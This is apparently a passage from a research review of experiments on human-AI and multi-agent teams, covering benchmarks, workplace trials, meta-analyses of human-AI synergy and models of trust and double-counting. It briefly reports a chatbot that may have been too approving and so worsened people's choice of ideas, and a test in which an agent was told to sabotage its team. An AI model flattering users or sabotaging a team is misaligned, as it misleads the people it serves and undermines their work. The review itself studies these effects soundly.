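Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, measured how good a teammate an AI system is, rather than the intelligence of the group. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight parts of teamwork, such as sharing information, taking initiative and resisting pressure to do something unsafe. In each task, the system joins a small team in which a scripted teammate causes a problem. To try to remove individual ability from the score, Wu and colleagues count only the tasks that the system can solve alone when it has all the facts. By contrast, c includes whatever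 ability the members bring.

The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests of resisting unsafe pressure and of reporting misconduct, but only 45% of the tests of emotional intelligence, in which a teammate who holds a key fact gets upset and withdraws. If Woolley's explanation of c is right, emotional intelligence is the skill an AI member most needs.

The eight scores don't all reflect one general talent for teamwork. Across the 19 systems in the main comparison, scores for sharing information correlate at 0.93 with scores for emotional intelligence but at −0.37 with scores for handling conflict. The negative correlation may be partly due to the scoring rule for conflict, which rewards firmness. None of the teammates was a person, so it is unknown whether a system with a high score would make a good member of a human group.

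Other researchers have measured teams made only of AI agents, usually by comparing the team with its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that such teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when the agents knew which of them was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, applied the same standard to MoltBook, a social platform with more than two million AI agents. They planted posts that contained hard questions, scattered pieces of information or a simple counting game. Together, the agents did worse on the hard questions than a single leading model, and most posts got no reply. Li and colleagues cite the 2010 paper and conclude that the platform lacks collective intelligence, but they define collective intelligence as doing better than the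 best individual, which is strong synergy and not c.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. One of its two parameters is also called c, but it is unrelated to the collective intelligence factor. The other, β, shows whether more agents would still add evidence (β above 0) or whether the team has reached a ceiling (β near 0). This would matter for a group that took on several AI members at once. Three copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so they might add little more than one copy would, while taking up three times as much of the conversation.

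## Do groups do better with an AI member than without one?

In most randomized experiments so far, groups with an AI system have done better work than groups without one, but the gains are often small and depend on the task. The results are more mixed when the AI replaces a person instead of joining a full group. None of the experiments measures c, and several gave the group an AI tool instead of an AI member.

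### Adding AI to a full team

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day online in mid-2024 working on real problems from their own business units, such as developing new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone and others in pairs, with one partner from research and development and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs also received a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July session) and an hour's training in using it. Experts who didn't know how each proposal was produced scored its quality from 1 to 10.

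Despite the title, the chatbot was a tool. The partners talked over Microsoft Teams while one of them shared a screen, and the chatbot only answered the prompts they typed.

The table shows average quality, in standard deviations above people who worked alone without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Proposals from pairs with the chatbot scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in quality than those from pairs without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The experiment had 115 pairs without AI and 126 with it, which gave it a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.36 or more, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

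Pairs with the AI chatbot averaged only 0.02 standard deviations higher in work quality than individuals with the chatbot, although the pairs used twice the labor.

About 15% of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth of all proposals, compared with 8% for individuals with AI, 10% for pairs without AI and 6% for individuals without AI. Procter & Gamble cared most about these top proposals. But 15% of 126 pairs is only about 19 proposals, and the lead of pairs with AI over individuals with AI (p = 0.06) and over pairs without AI (p = 0.19) could be due to chance.

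Each person or pair first wrote five ideas, then chose one and developed it, so the researchers could see which stage the chatbot helped with. The chatbot raised the average quality of the five ideas, but people with AI were worse at choosing among them. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have been too approving, or that people find it harder to judge ideas that aren't fully their own.

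Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, was a paid consultant to the company in 2021 and 2022.

Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, found a larger gain. At Tsinghua University, they assigned 435 working professionals and students to 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some had one ChatGPT account running GPT-4, and some had an account for every member. The teams with AI used ChatGPT as a tool. Each team wrote a series of articles about job hunting for college students and a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain, and six online judges rated each piece of work from 1 to 10.

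Teams without AI averaged 5.59 for overall quality, teams with one ChatGPT account 5.99, and teams with several 5.97. Li and colleagues emphasize how little this is. AI explained only 3.7% of the variation in quality, whereas they cite figures of 20 to 60% from experiments on individuals. But the percentage makes the gain look smaller than it is. If a share p of the teams has AI, and AI raises quality by d standard deviations, it explains a share of the variation of about

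p(1 − p)d²

Two-thirds of the teams had AI, so 3.7% corresponds to a d of about 0.41. That is nearly three times the gain for pairs at Procter & Gamble, but that estimate is uncertain enough for the two results to be compatible. The Tsinghua analysis treats each team's two pieces of work as separate observations, which may make the result look more certain than it is.

Giving every member an account brought no further gain. After adjusting for team characteristics, the estimated difference in quality between teams with several accounts and teams with one was −0.02 points. Li and colleagues report that their data favor "no difference" by more than a thousand to one, but that ratio depends on which effects they considered plausible in advance. Getting a ratio so high from these data would require allowing for effects of a hundred points or more on a ten-point scale. Their plausible range for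 the difference, −0.30 to 0.17, is more informative. Several accounts could have been slightly better or worse than one, but the extra accounts can't have added nearly as much as the first one did.

Teams with several ChatGPT accounts were also more likely to do either very well or very badly. They tended to do better when one or two members wrote most of the text entered into ChatGPT, but this is only a correlation, and the reason may be that those teams had an unusually capable member. None of the AI teams finished faster than the human-only teams.

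Li and colleagues later had 139 people do the same two tasks alone with ChatGPT. Their average quality was 5.22, below even the teams without AI, although they worked much faster. This seems to conflict with the Procter & Gamble result, where one person with AI did about as well as two. But these people came from a separate, later sample, so the comparison with teams isn't randomized, and a different panel of judges scored their work.

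### One chatbot for two people

*Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) reports that pairs did better when one partner had a chatbot than when both did, the opposite of what we would expect if AI helped a team mainly by making each member more capable. In the study, 120 students at a Chinese university worked face to face in 60 pairs. Every pair first wrote a press release about an electric bicycle without AI. They then wrote one about a pair of augmented-reality glasses, this time with Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers gave Kimi to one partner in 40 of the pairs and to both partners in the other 20. Each user consulted Kimi on their own computer, so it was a tool rather than a member of the group.

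Marketing professionals rated the press releases from 1 to 7. Pairs with one Kimi user averaged 5.65 and pairs with two averaged 5.25, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Pairs with one Kimi user also finished in 10 minutes instead of 15.

The same 60 pairs had averaged 4.98 on the first press release, which they wrote without AI in about 30 minutes. This was the only comparison with human-only work, and it wasn't randomized. The pairs always did the AI task second, and it was about a different product, so practice or an easier topic could explain some of the improvement in quality, though they less easily explain the time saved.

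To explain why one chatbot was better than two, the researchers compared what the partners said to each other. Partners discussed a wider range of things and disagreed more when only one of them had Kimi. When both had it, they probably brought similar material to the conversation. Pairs whose members differed more also wrote better press releases, but the researchers didn't assign pairs to differ, so this link could have other causes.

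### An AI member that looks things up

In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that was a full member of its group. Over three weeks in August, groups of four or five baseball fans discussed upcoming Major League games in a text chat and forecast the results. At any time, half of the groups had an agent called Scout, which followed the conversation, searched the web for facts the group seemed to be missing, and posted them without being asked. The groups alternated between having Scout and not having it, switching after every question. About three groups with Scout and three without forecast each of the 34 games. Each discussion lasted four and a half minutes, and Scout wrote 18% of the messages in its groups.

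Some questions asked which team would win. Groups with Scout picked the winner in 42 of 55 forecasts (76.4%) and groups without it in 33 of 55 (60.0%), excluding a few forecasts that were too close to call. Schumann and colleagues report p = 0.050 for this difference. That matches a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement; the usual two-sided test gives about 0.10. The evidence is stronger on a finer measure that also counts how far off each forecast was, with an average error 25% smaller for groups with Scout (p = 0.006).

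The other questions were about whether the two teams together would score more or fewer runs than the bookmakers' line. Groups with Scout were right 41.2% of the time, and groups without it 44.9%. Across both types of question, accuracy was 59.4% with Scout and 52.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that an AI member helps only when the people already know something about the task, because these fans seemed to be guessing about runs. But the difficulty of the question may matter more. Bookmakers set the line so that a game is about equally likely to finish above or below it, which means public information gives any forecaster little advantage. Picking winners is easier because one team is often much stronger.

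The gain on winners was probably also smaller than it looked. Groups with Scout picked teams that should have won about 56% of the time, according to the Las Vegas odds. Bookmakers already account for most of what an agent can find on the web in a few minutes, so the groups' 76% success rate probably includes a good deal of luck.

Three of the four researchers work at Unanimous AI, the company that built both Scout and the chat platform. The researchers didn't name the AI model behind Scout or test how well it would have forecast alone.

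### Giving the AI a person's seat

The experiments described so far added AI to a full team, so the team with AI had more resources than the team without it. Other researchers have kept the group at two and replaced one of the people with an AI.

In the largest such experiment, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many online advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. They shared a workspace with a chat window, and either partner could rewrite the text or change the picture. The agent worked as a member of the pair and could do everything a human partner could except submit a finished ad.

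People working with the AI agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people paired with each other, but fewer ads per pair. The published totals work out to about 5.8 ads per human-AI pair and 7.7 per human pair, so replacing a person with AI cut a pair's output by about a quarter while halving the human labor.

It is also unclear how much the agent contributed to that output. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, as Ju and Aral point out, so one person without AI might have made just as many ads. Two people had to agree on each ad before submitting it, and that by itself would have slowed them down.

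Ju and Aral had 1,200 other people rate the ads on seven-point scales. The mixed pairs scored 0.33 points higher than the human pairs on text and 0.13 points lower on images. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on ads from either kind of pair. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads with better text got slightly more clicks and ads with better images cost less per click, so the two kinds of pair performed about the same overall.

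The results are less favorable to AI on creative tasks. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* (Lai and Beaty, 2026) compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. The partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects and writing short stories, so the AI was again a member. The mixed pairs seemed more creative, but Lai and Beaty attribute this mainly to the AI's longer answers. The mixed pairs' ideas were no more original or varied than the human pairs'. People's contributions were less creative when their partner was an AI, and the advantage of having a human partner grew over time.

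Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, also had people think of unusual uses for objects, but they kept GPT-4 from being wordy by limiting it to one idea per turn, in a single sentence. Each of 62 students spent four minutes working with another person and four with GPT-4. Ideas from the GPT-4 sessions scored 0.11 points lower for originality on a five-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.37 lower to 0.16 higher. Hemmatian and colleagues conclude that the two partners were equivalent, meaning that any real difference is probably less than a third of a point. This fits Lai and Beaty's conclusion that much of the AI's apparent advantage came from the length of its answers, but not their finding that people did worse with an AI partner.

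PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* reports that human pairs were more original in a third experiment, in which researchers in Germany assigned 202 students to work with another person, with Google or with ChatGPT. Each ChatGPT user had a chatbot to themselves, so it was closer to a tool than to a group member.

Adding AI to a group may help with creative work even if replacing a person with AI doesn't. In *Group-AI collaboration enhances creativity performance*, 96 university students each worked in a human-only group, in a group with AI, and alone with AI to come up with scientific ideas. The researchers report that the groups with AI had better creative performance.

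### Earlier experiments with simpler machines

Two experiments from before the current wave of chatbots show that a team's performance depends on more than the AI's skill. In one, *Super Mario Meets AI* by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, an automated player replaced a human teammate in a video game. The automated player was better at the game than people were, but the teams' performance fell. The Procter & Gamble researchers, who cite this experiment as a warning, attribute the result to lower trust and coordination failures. In Steiner's terms, the automated player raised the team's potential but caused process loss that outweighed the gain.

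In 2017, Shirado and Christakis put simple bots with no special skill into online groups of people who had to solve a coordination problem. The groups solved it faster when the bots' choices were slightly random. This is probably because groups get stuck when everyone has settled on a choice that works for their immediate neighbors but not for the whole group, and an occasional random move forces people to try something else.

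### Which tasks gained

The experiments with language models differ in the AI's role and in the kinds of work they covered:

| Experiment | Role of the AI | Better with AI | No better or worse with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Tool | Product proposals by pairs (uncertain) | Choosing the best idea |
| Li and colleagues | Tool | Articles and business strategy | Time taken |
| *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* | Tool | Press releases (not a randomized comparison) | Quality when both partners had AI instead of one |
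| Schumann and colleagues | Member | Picking winners | Forecasting total runs |
| Ju and Aral | Member, replacing a person | Ad text, ads per worker | Ad images, ads per pair, results on X |
| Lai and Beaty | Member, replacing a person | Nothing, once length is taken into account | Originality of people's own ideas |
| Hemmatian and colleagues | Member, replacing a person | Nothing | Originality |

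Groups gained mostly on tasks that today's language models do well by themselves, such as writing persuasive text, drafting a strategy or looking up facts. Ju and Aral's experiment gives the best evidence for this, because the same agent worked on text and images in the same session, and people who left more of the work to it had better text but not better images.

The Procter & Gamble experiment also suggests that much of the gain came directly from the chatbot's output. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of its sentences in their final proposals. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff market-oriented ones. That difference disappeared among people working alone with AI, so the chatbot seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a colleague from the other department would have had.

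AI may have helped individuals more than pairs because it supplied the specialty that a person working alone lacks and a pair already has. The researchers estimate that about 40% of the gain for individuals came from help that a pair could also use, and the other 60% from the chatbot standing in for a colleague. The 40% is the gain for pairs, 0.15, divided by the gain for individuals, 0.37. But those two estimates are so uncertain that the difference between them could be chance, and the researchers call the split indicative.

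Longer answers could explain some of the gains too. At Procter & Gamble, proposals from people with AI were more than twice as long as those from individuals without it. The researchers checked whether evaluators favored length and found no relation between length and quality among people without AI. But few of those people would have written proposals as long as the ones with AI, so the check can't rule out an effect of length. Lai and Beaty's result is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although they studied a different kind of task.

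Almost none of these experiments scored the AI working alone on the same task, so they can't show how much of a mixed group's result the AI could have produced by itself.

### What the older models limit

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, even those that appeared in 2026. Ju and Aral collected their ads in October 2024, and the Procter & Gamble workshops ran from May to July that year. Current systems are much more capable, so groups using them would probably gain more on writing and strategy. The weakness with images may be out of date, since it depended on GPT-4o's ability to choose pictures and on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time.

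The Procter & Gamble researchers note that their participants had little experience writing prompts, and they expect larger gains as people learn. But a more capable AI could raise a mixed group's score while reducing what the people add to it.

Better models won't necessarily fix problems that had little to do with the AI's ability. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski's automated player was already better than its human teammates, and the team still did worse. In the study of unequal access, a second copy of the chatbot seems to have made pairs do worse because it gave both partners similar material. A second copy of a better chatbot might do the same.

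### More similar ideas

Work by groups with AI is often better, and also more similar from group to group. Ju and Aral measured the similarity of ads with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated how far each ad was from the average ad made by the same kind of pair. The distance was about 0.30 for human pairs and about 0.09 less for human-AI pairs. Ads were also more alike when people left more of the work to the AI agent.

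The Procter & Gamble researchers found the same tendency toward similar ideas in the proposals they studied. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found it among people who used ChatGPT to invent toys from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of their ideas shared overlapping concepts.

Giving each group a different chatbot might not help much. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different chatbots gave very similar answers, even though each chatbot could match or exceed people on individual creative tasks.

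Keeping people involved may preserve some variety. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared story-writing networks made up of people, AI agents or both. Over time, the mixed networks' stories became more varied than those of the AI-only networks. This finding doesn't show that adding AI to a human network increases variety, because it doesn't compare mixed networks with human-only ones.

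A single team may never notice that its proposal resembles other teams' proposals, and for that team the similarity may not matter. It matters to an organization that collects many proposals and uses only the best. Suppose a company collects 20, and their quality varies independently. On average, the best will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose that AI raises the average by 0.15 standard deviations, as it did for pairs at Procter & Gamble, but makes the proposals so similar that their quality scores correlate at ρ. If the spread of quality stays the same, the best proposal will on average be

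0.15 + 1.87 × √(1 − ρ)

standard deviations above the old mean. The square root is there because similar proposals tend to succeed or fail together, and collecting more of them is no protection against a weakness that they all share. If ρ is 0, the best proposal scores 2.02, and AI has helped. If ρ is about 0.15, the advantage has disappeared, and at 0.3 the best proposal scores 1.71, which is worse than without AI.

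The researchers in these experiments measured how similar the texts were, not ρ, and two similar proposals can still differ in quality. At Procter & Gamble, the gap between the best and worst of the five initial ideas was about the same with and without AI, and pairs with AI had the most proposals in the top tenth. But the evaluators scored each proposal separately, so two nearly identical proposals could both have ranked in the top tenth, even though the company would have had little use for the second.

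## Does a mixed group beat the AI working alone?

Researchers have often tested whether one person working with an AI does better than the AI alone, and they have recently begun to test this for groups.

### The 2024 verdict

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, giving 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39 lower.

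The result depended heavily on who was better alone. Where the people were better than the AI, the combination beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so if these experiments were repeated today, the AI would more often be ahead, the case in which combinations did worse.

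The kind of task mattered too. Combinations scored 0.27 below the better partner when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above it when people had to create something. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something usually includes routine work that a person can leave to the AI, such as filling in the details of a picture. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave each of them separate parts of the task in advance. Those averaged 0.22 above the better partner, but with so few experiments the true average could be well below zero.

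In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The result therefore mostly applies to AI as an adviser, not as a group member.

One set of experiments shows how a person can gain from an AI and still drag it down. The researchers used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if their mistakes are unrelated |
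|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

On the hotel reviews, people gained 14 points from the AI but finished 4 points behind it. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 48 reviews in 100, and the AI would have been right on 33 of those. A person who gave way in a share s of the disagreements, with no idea which ones to pick, would score

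55 + (33 − 15) × s

Setting this equal to 69 gives an s of about 0.78, so the result is what we would expect if people sided with the AI about four times out of five and chose the exceptions at random. People who always sided with the AI would have scored 73%. Overruling the AI raises the score only if the person is right in more than half of those cases, and here they would have been right in less than a third.

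On the bird task, the combination came within 5 points of the highest score possible from the two sets of answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The reanalysis, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

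Berger and colleagues went back to all 74 papers and recorded how each experiment worked. Typically, people came for one session, had no practice, answered about 30 questions and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave any feedback of that kind. The researchers then compared synergy with and without feedback, taking into account whether the AI explained its recommendations:

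| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy, in standard deviations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

They think an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against the right answer and learn how reliable the AI is. Someone who never sees the right answer may find the explanation convincing whether or not the AI is correct.

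The clearest result in the table is the negative one for explanations without feedback. The positive figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons, and its plausible range includes zero. The press release carried by idw, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), says these combinations tend to outperform the better partner, which is a generous reading. In the other 74 comparisons with feedback, which had no explanations, the feedback made no clear difference.

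No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from something else about those 10 papers. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues included the other characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded in their analysis, but they still describe the results as correlational.

In three of the studies, the researchers could follow participants from question to question, and found that people learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals to go on. That would bring a combination up to the AI's level, but to beat the AI, people would have to learn which of its answers to reject. The reanalysis is a good reason to think that the 2024 average understates what experienced users can do, but it is much weaker evidence that they would beat an AI more accurate than they are.

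### Misplaced trust

Even people who know that an AI is good may not rely on it enough. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, measured this with data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they analyzed, 315 people first answered alone and said how confident they were, then saw an AI's response and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

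People working with GPT-4o, the stronger AI, were right 85.1% of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, a difference too large to be chance. People working with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B were right 79.5% of the time, effectively a tie with the 78.7% that the AI scored alone.

Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. When people and GPT-4o disagreed, people chose GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the person's confidence and on how often the AI got that question right over repeated attempts. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%.

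That recovers most of the loss, but it still isn't synergy. The rule didn't beat GPT-4o alone, even though it used the AI's success rate on that exact question, which no real user knows. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real people, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning and notice when it was bad.

Estimates of how well the AI does alone vary widely. Riedl and Weidmann tested the same two systems on questions in the same subjects and found that GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 39%, far below the 88.4% and 78.7% that Kong and colleagues reported. Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI gave a definite answer, which probably explains part of the gap. If Llama's solo score were 39%, a result of 79.5% with a person would look like very large synergy.

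### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating the AI's opinion as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose a doctor scores evidence in points, positive for disease and negative against it. The points are log odds, so independent pieces of evidence add up. A shadow on the X-ray is worth +1.0, the patient's age −0.8 and the absence of pain −0.5. The total is −0.3, or a 43% chance of disease. An AI that has seen only the X-ray then reports +1.0. This is not new evidence, so the total should stay at −0.3. If the doctor adds the AI's point anyway, the shadow is counted twice, and the total rises to +0.7, or a 67% chance, which changes the diagnosis.

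Kong and colleagues turn this into a general model. The person and the AI each hold a number of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap decides by

person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

where a trust of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. The AI then helps only if its evidence, as a fraction of the person's, is greater than

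(trust + 2 × overlap − 2) / trust

With a trust of 1 and an overlap of 0.9, the AI needs at least 80% as much evidence as the person has. Another formula gives the point at which the AI does better without the person. For someone who is right 80% of the time alone and has a trust of 1, the two formulas come to this:

| Overlap | The person does better alone if the AI's accuracy is below | The AI does better alone if its accuracy is above |
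|---|---|---|
| 10% | (never) | 98% |
| 50% | (never) | 86% |
| 90% | 77% | 81% |

The range of AI accuracy in which the person and the AI do best together shrinks as their overlap grows. Trusting the AI less can partly protect the person from double-counting. With a trust of 0.5 and an overlap of 90%, the AI starts to help when it is right 74% of the time, rather than 77%.

WebWire's announcement of the study, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, makes the stronger claim that with a lot of overlap the team can do worse than either member would alone. That doesn't follow from the formulas. In this model, a weaker member, human or AI, can make the team do worse than the stronger member would alone, but the team always does at least as well as the weaker member would.

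Accuracy also falls only slightly. For the same person, who is right 80% of the time, a trust of 1 lowers accuracy to about 78.6% under the worst combination of overlap and AI ability. In ChatBench the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so people lost far more accuracy by trusting GPT-4o too little than by double-counting.

Double-counting does more harm when a decision depends on how sure someone is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and they work from different evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same scan in the same way and flags exactly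 the patients the doctor flags, the chance is still 6.5%. If the doctor took the AI's flags as independent confirmation and treated these patients, about 14 in 15 of those treated would be healthy.

### Errors have to differ

An AI and a person can beat the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 70. If the person misses the same 20 questions as the AI, and 10 more, no way of combining their answers can score above 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person is right on 14 of the 20 questions the AI misses, so at least one of them is right on 94 questions.

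A person and an AI that make different mistakes still need to know whose answer to accept when they disagree. If they have only their two answers to go on, they can do no better than always following the AI, which scores 80. To beat that, they need something more, such as a reliable sense of how confident each of them should be.

A group can also get this information by counting votes. If two people who are each right 70% of the time agree with each other and disagree with the AI, the odds that they are right are (0.7 / 0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, before counting the AI's vote. An AI that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the group should side with the people, and a simple majority vote among the three is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, and the majority vote is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The majority vote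 and the AI alone do equally well when the AI is right 84.5% of the time. If five such people all agree, their odds are 69 to 1, enough to overrule an AI that is right up to 98.6% of the time.

So a group of people could, in principle, be useful alongside an AI far too strong for one person to help. The calculation assumes that everyone's mistakes are unrelated. People who have read the same AI answer before voting will probably share its mistakes, and then five votes may be little more accurate than one.

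Berger and colleagues say that synergy is well documented when answers are collected independently and combined with a formula. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI diagnoses of short case descriptions and found that the mixed groups were the most accurate. This kind of pooling resembles the "nominal" groups of brainstorming research. The result shows that people still know something the AI doesn't, but not that they would share it in a discussion.

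### A mixed group that beat both

The best evidence of synergy in a group comes from a word-guessing game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recruited 503 people online to look for hidden words such as "compass" and "satellite". After each guess, players saw a software-generated score for how close its meaning was to that of the hidden word, with an exact match scoring about 202. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In the group games, a different player took each round and saw the best guess so far.

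The researchers compared groups of people, groups of copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and mixed groups in which each round went at random to a person or to Gemini. They scored each group by its best guess so far, averaged over the ten rounds. The mixed groups averaged 87.8 and the Gemini groups 65.3, with the human groups in between.

Gemini nearly always guessed words close to the hint, even when the hint was poor, so it got stuck. People tried something quite different when the hint was poor and stayed close when it was good. In the mixed groups, Gemini did 0.62 standard deviations better than it did among copies of itself, while people did no better than they did among other people. Apparently, the people got Gemini unstuck, and Gemini then made quick progress from a promising word.

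Making Gemini's guesses more random didn't produce the same gain, and neither did letting its copies pass on advice or their full guess history. Mixing Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the average somewhat, to 72.8. So some of the benefit came from combining players with different habits, but people added more than a second AI did.

The human groups caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so the AI mainly added speed. People were also better than the AI at this game, which is the situation where Vaccaro and colleagues had found synergy. Players never talked to one another and didn't know that some of the guesses came from an AI. A group in a meeting would face the problems of trust and conversation that this design removes.

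Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, got the opposite result, but without any real people. They gave an AI agent 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology, either alone or with one or two simulated colleagues played by the same AI model. They told one colleague to focus on the data and the other on the research question. The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one colleague, and 0.63 with both.

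The larger team exchanged more messages but often failed to get useful suggestions into the final answer. When the researchers had the team start by writing down who knew what and who had to approve each step, the three-member team's score rose by 0.13, to about 0.76. This is a plausible example of process loss and a way to reduce it. But simulated colleagues that run on the same model as the agent can't bring the knowledge that real archaeologists would, so the experiment can't show whether real people would have been worth adding.

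### Teams made only of AI

A single AI agent may be too easy a standard for a mixed group, because an organization could also use several agents together. The evidence on whether several agents beat one is mixed.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams of four different models discussed questions from five standard tests and then voted. The shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% mentioned earlier is measured against an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. Against the best single model, the teams look less bad:

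| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who was most expert on each question | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

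The ordinary team was far behind only on mathematics. With 100 questions per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Teams that knew which member was most expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but the researchers identified the expert partly by checking who had answered correctly, which a team could not know in practice.

In survival exercises where one agent had all the relevant knowledge, teams did much worse than that agent, and larger teams did worse still. The teams tended to compromise, which hurt their performance but also meant that an agent told to sabotage the team did little damage.

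More capable models haven't removed the coordination problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 2026 models on tasks in which several users needed the same limited resource. In one, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that couldn't cover all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent that could message the others, the agents achieved 30%. With a smaller Claude model, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

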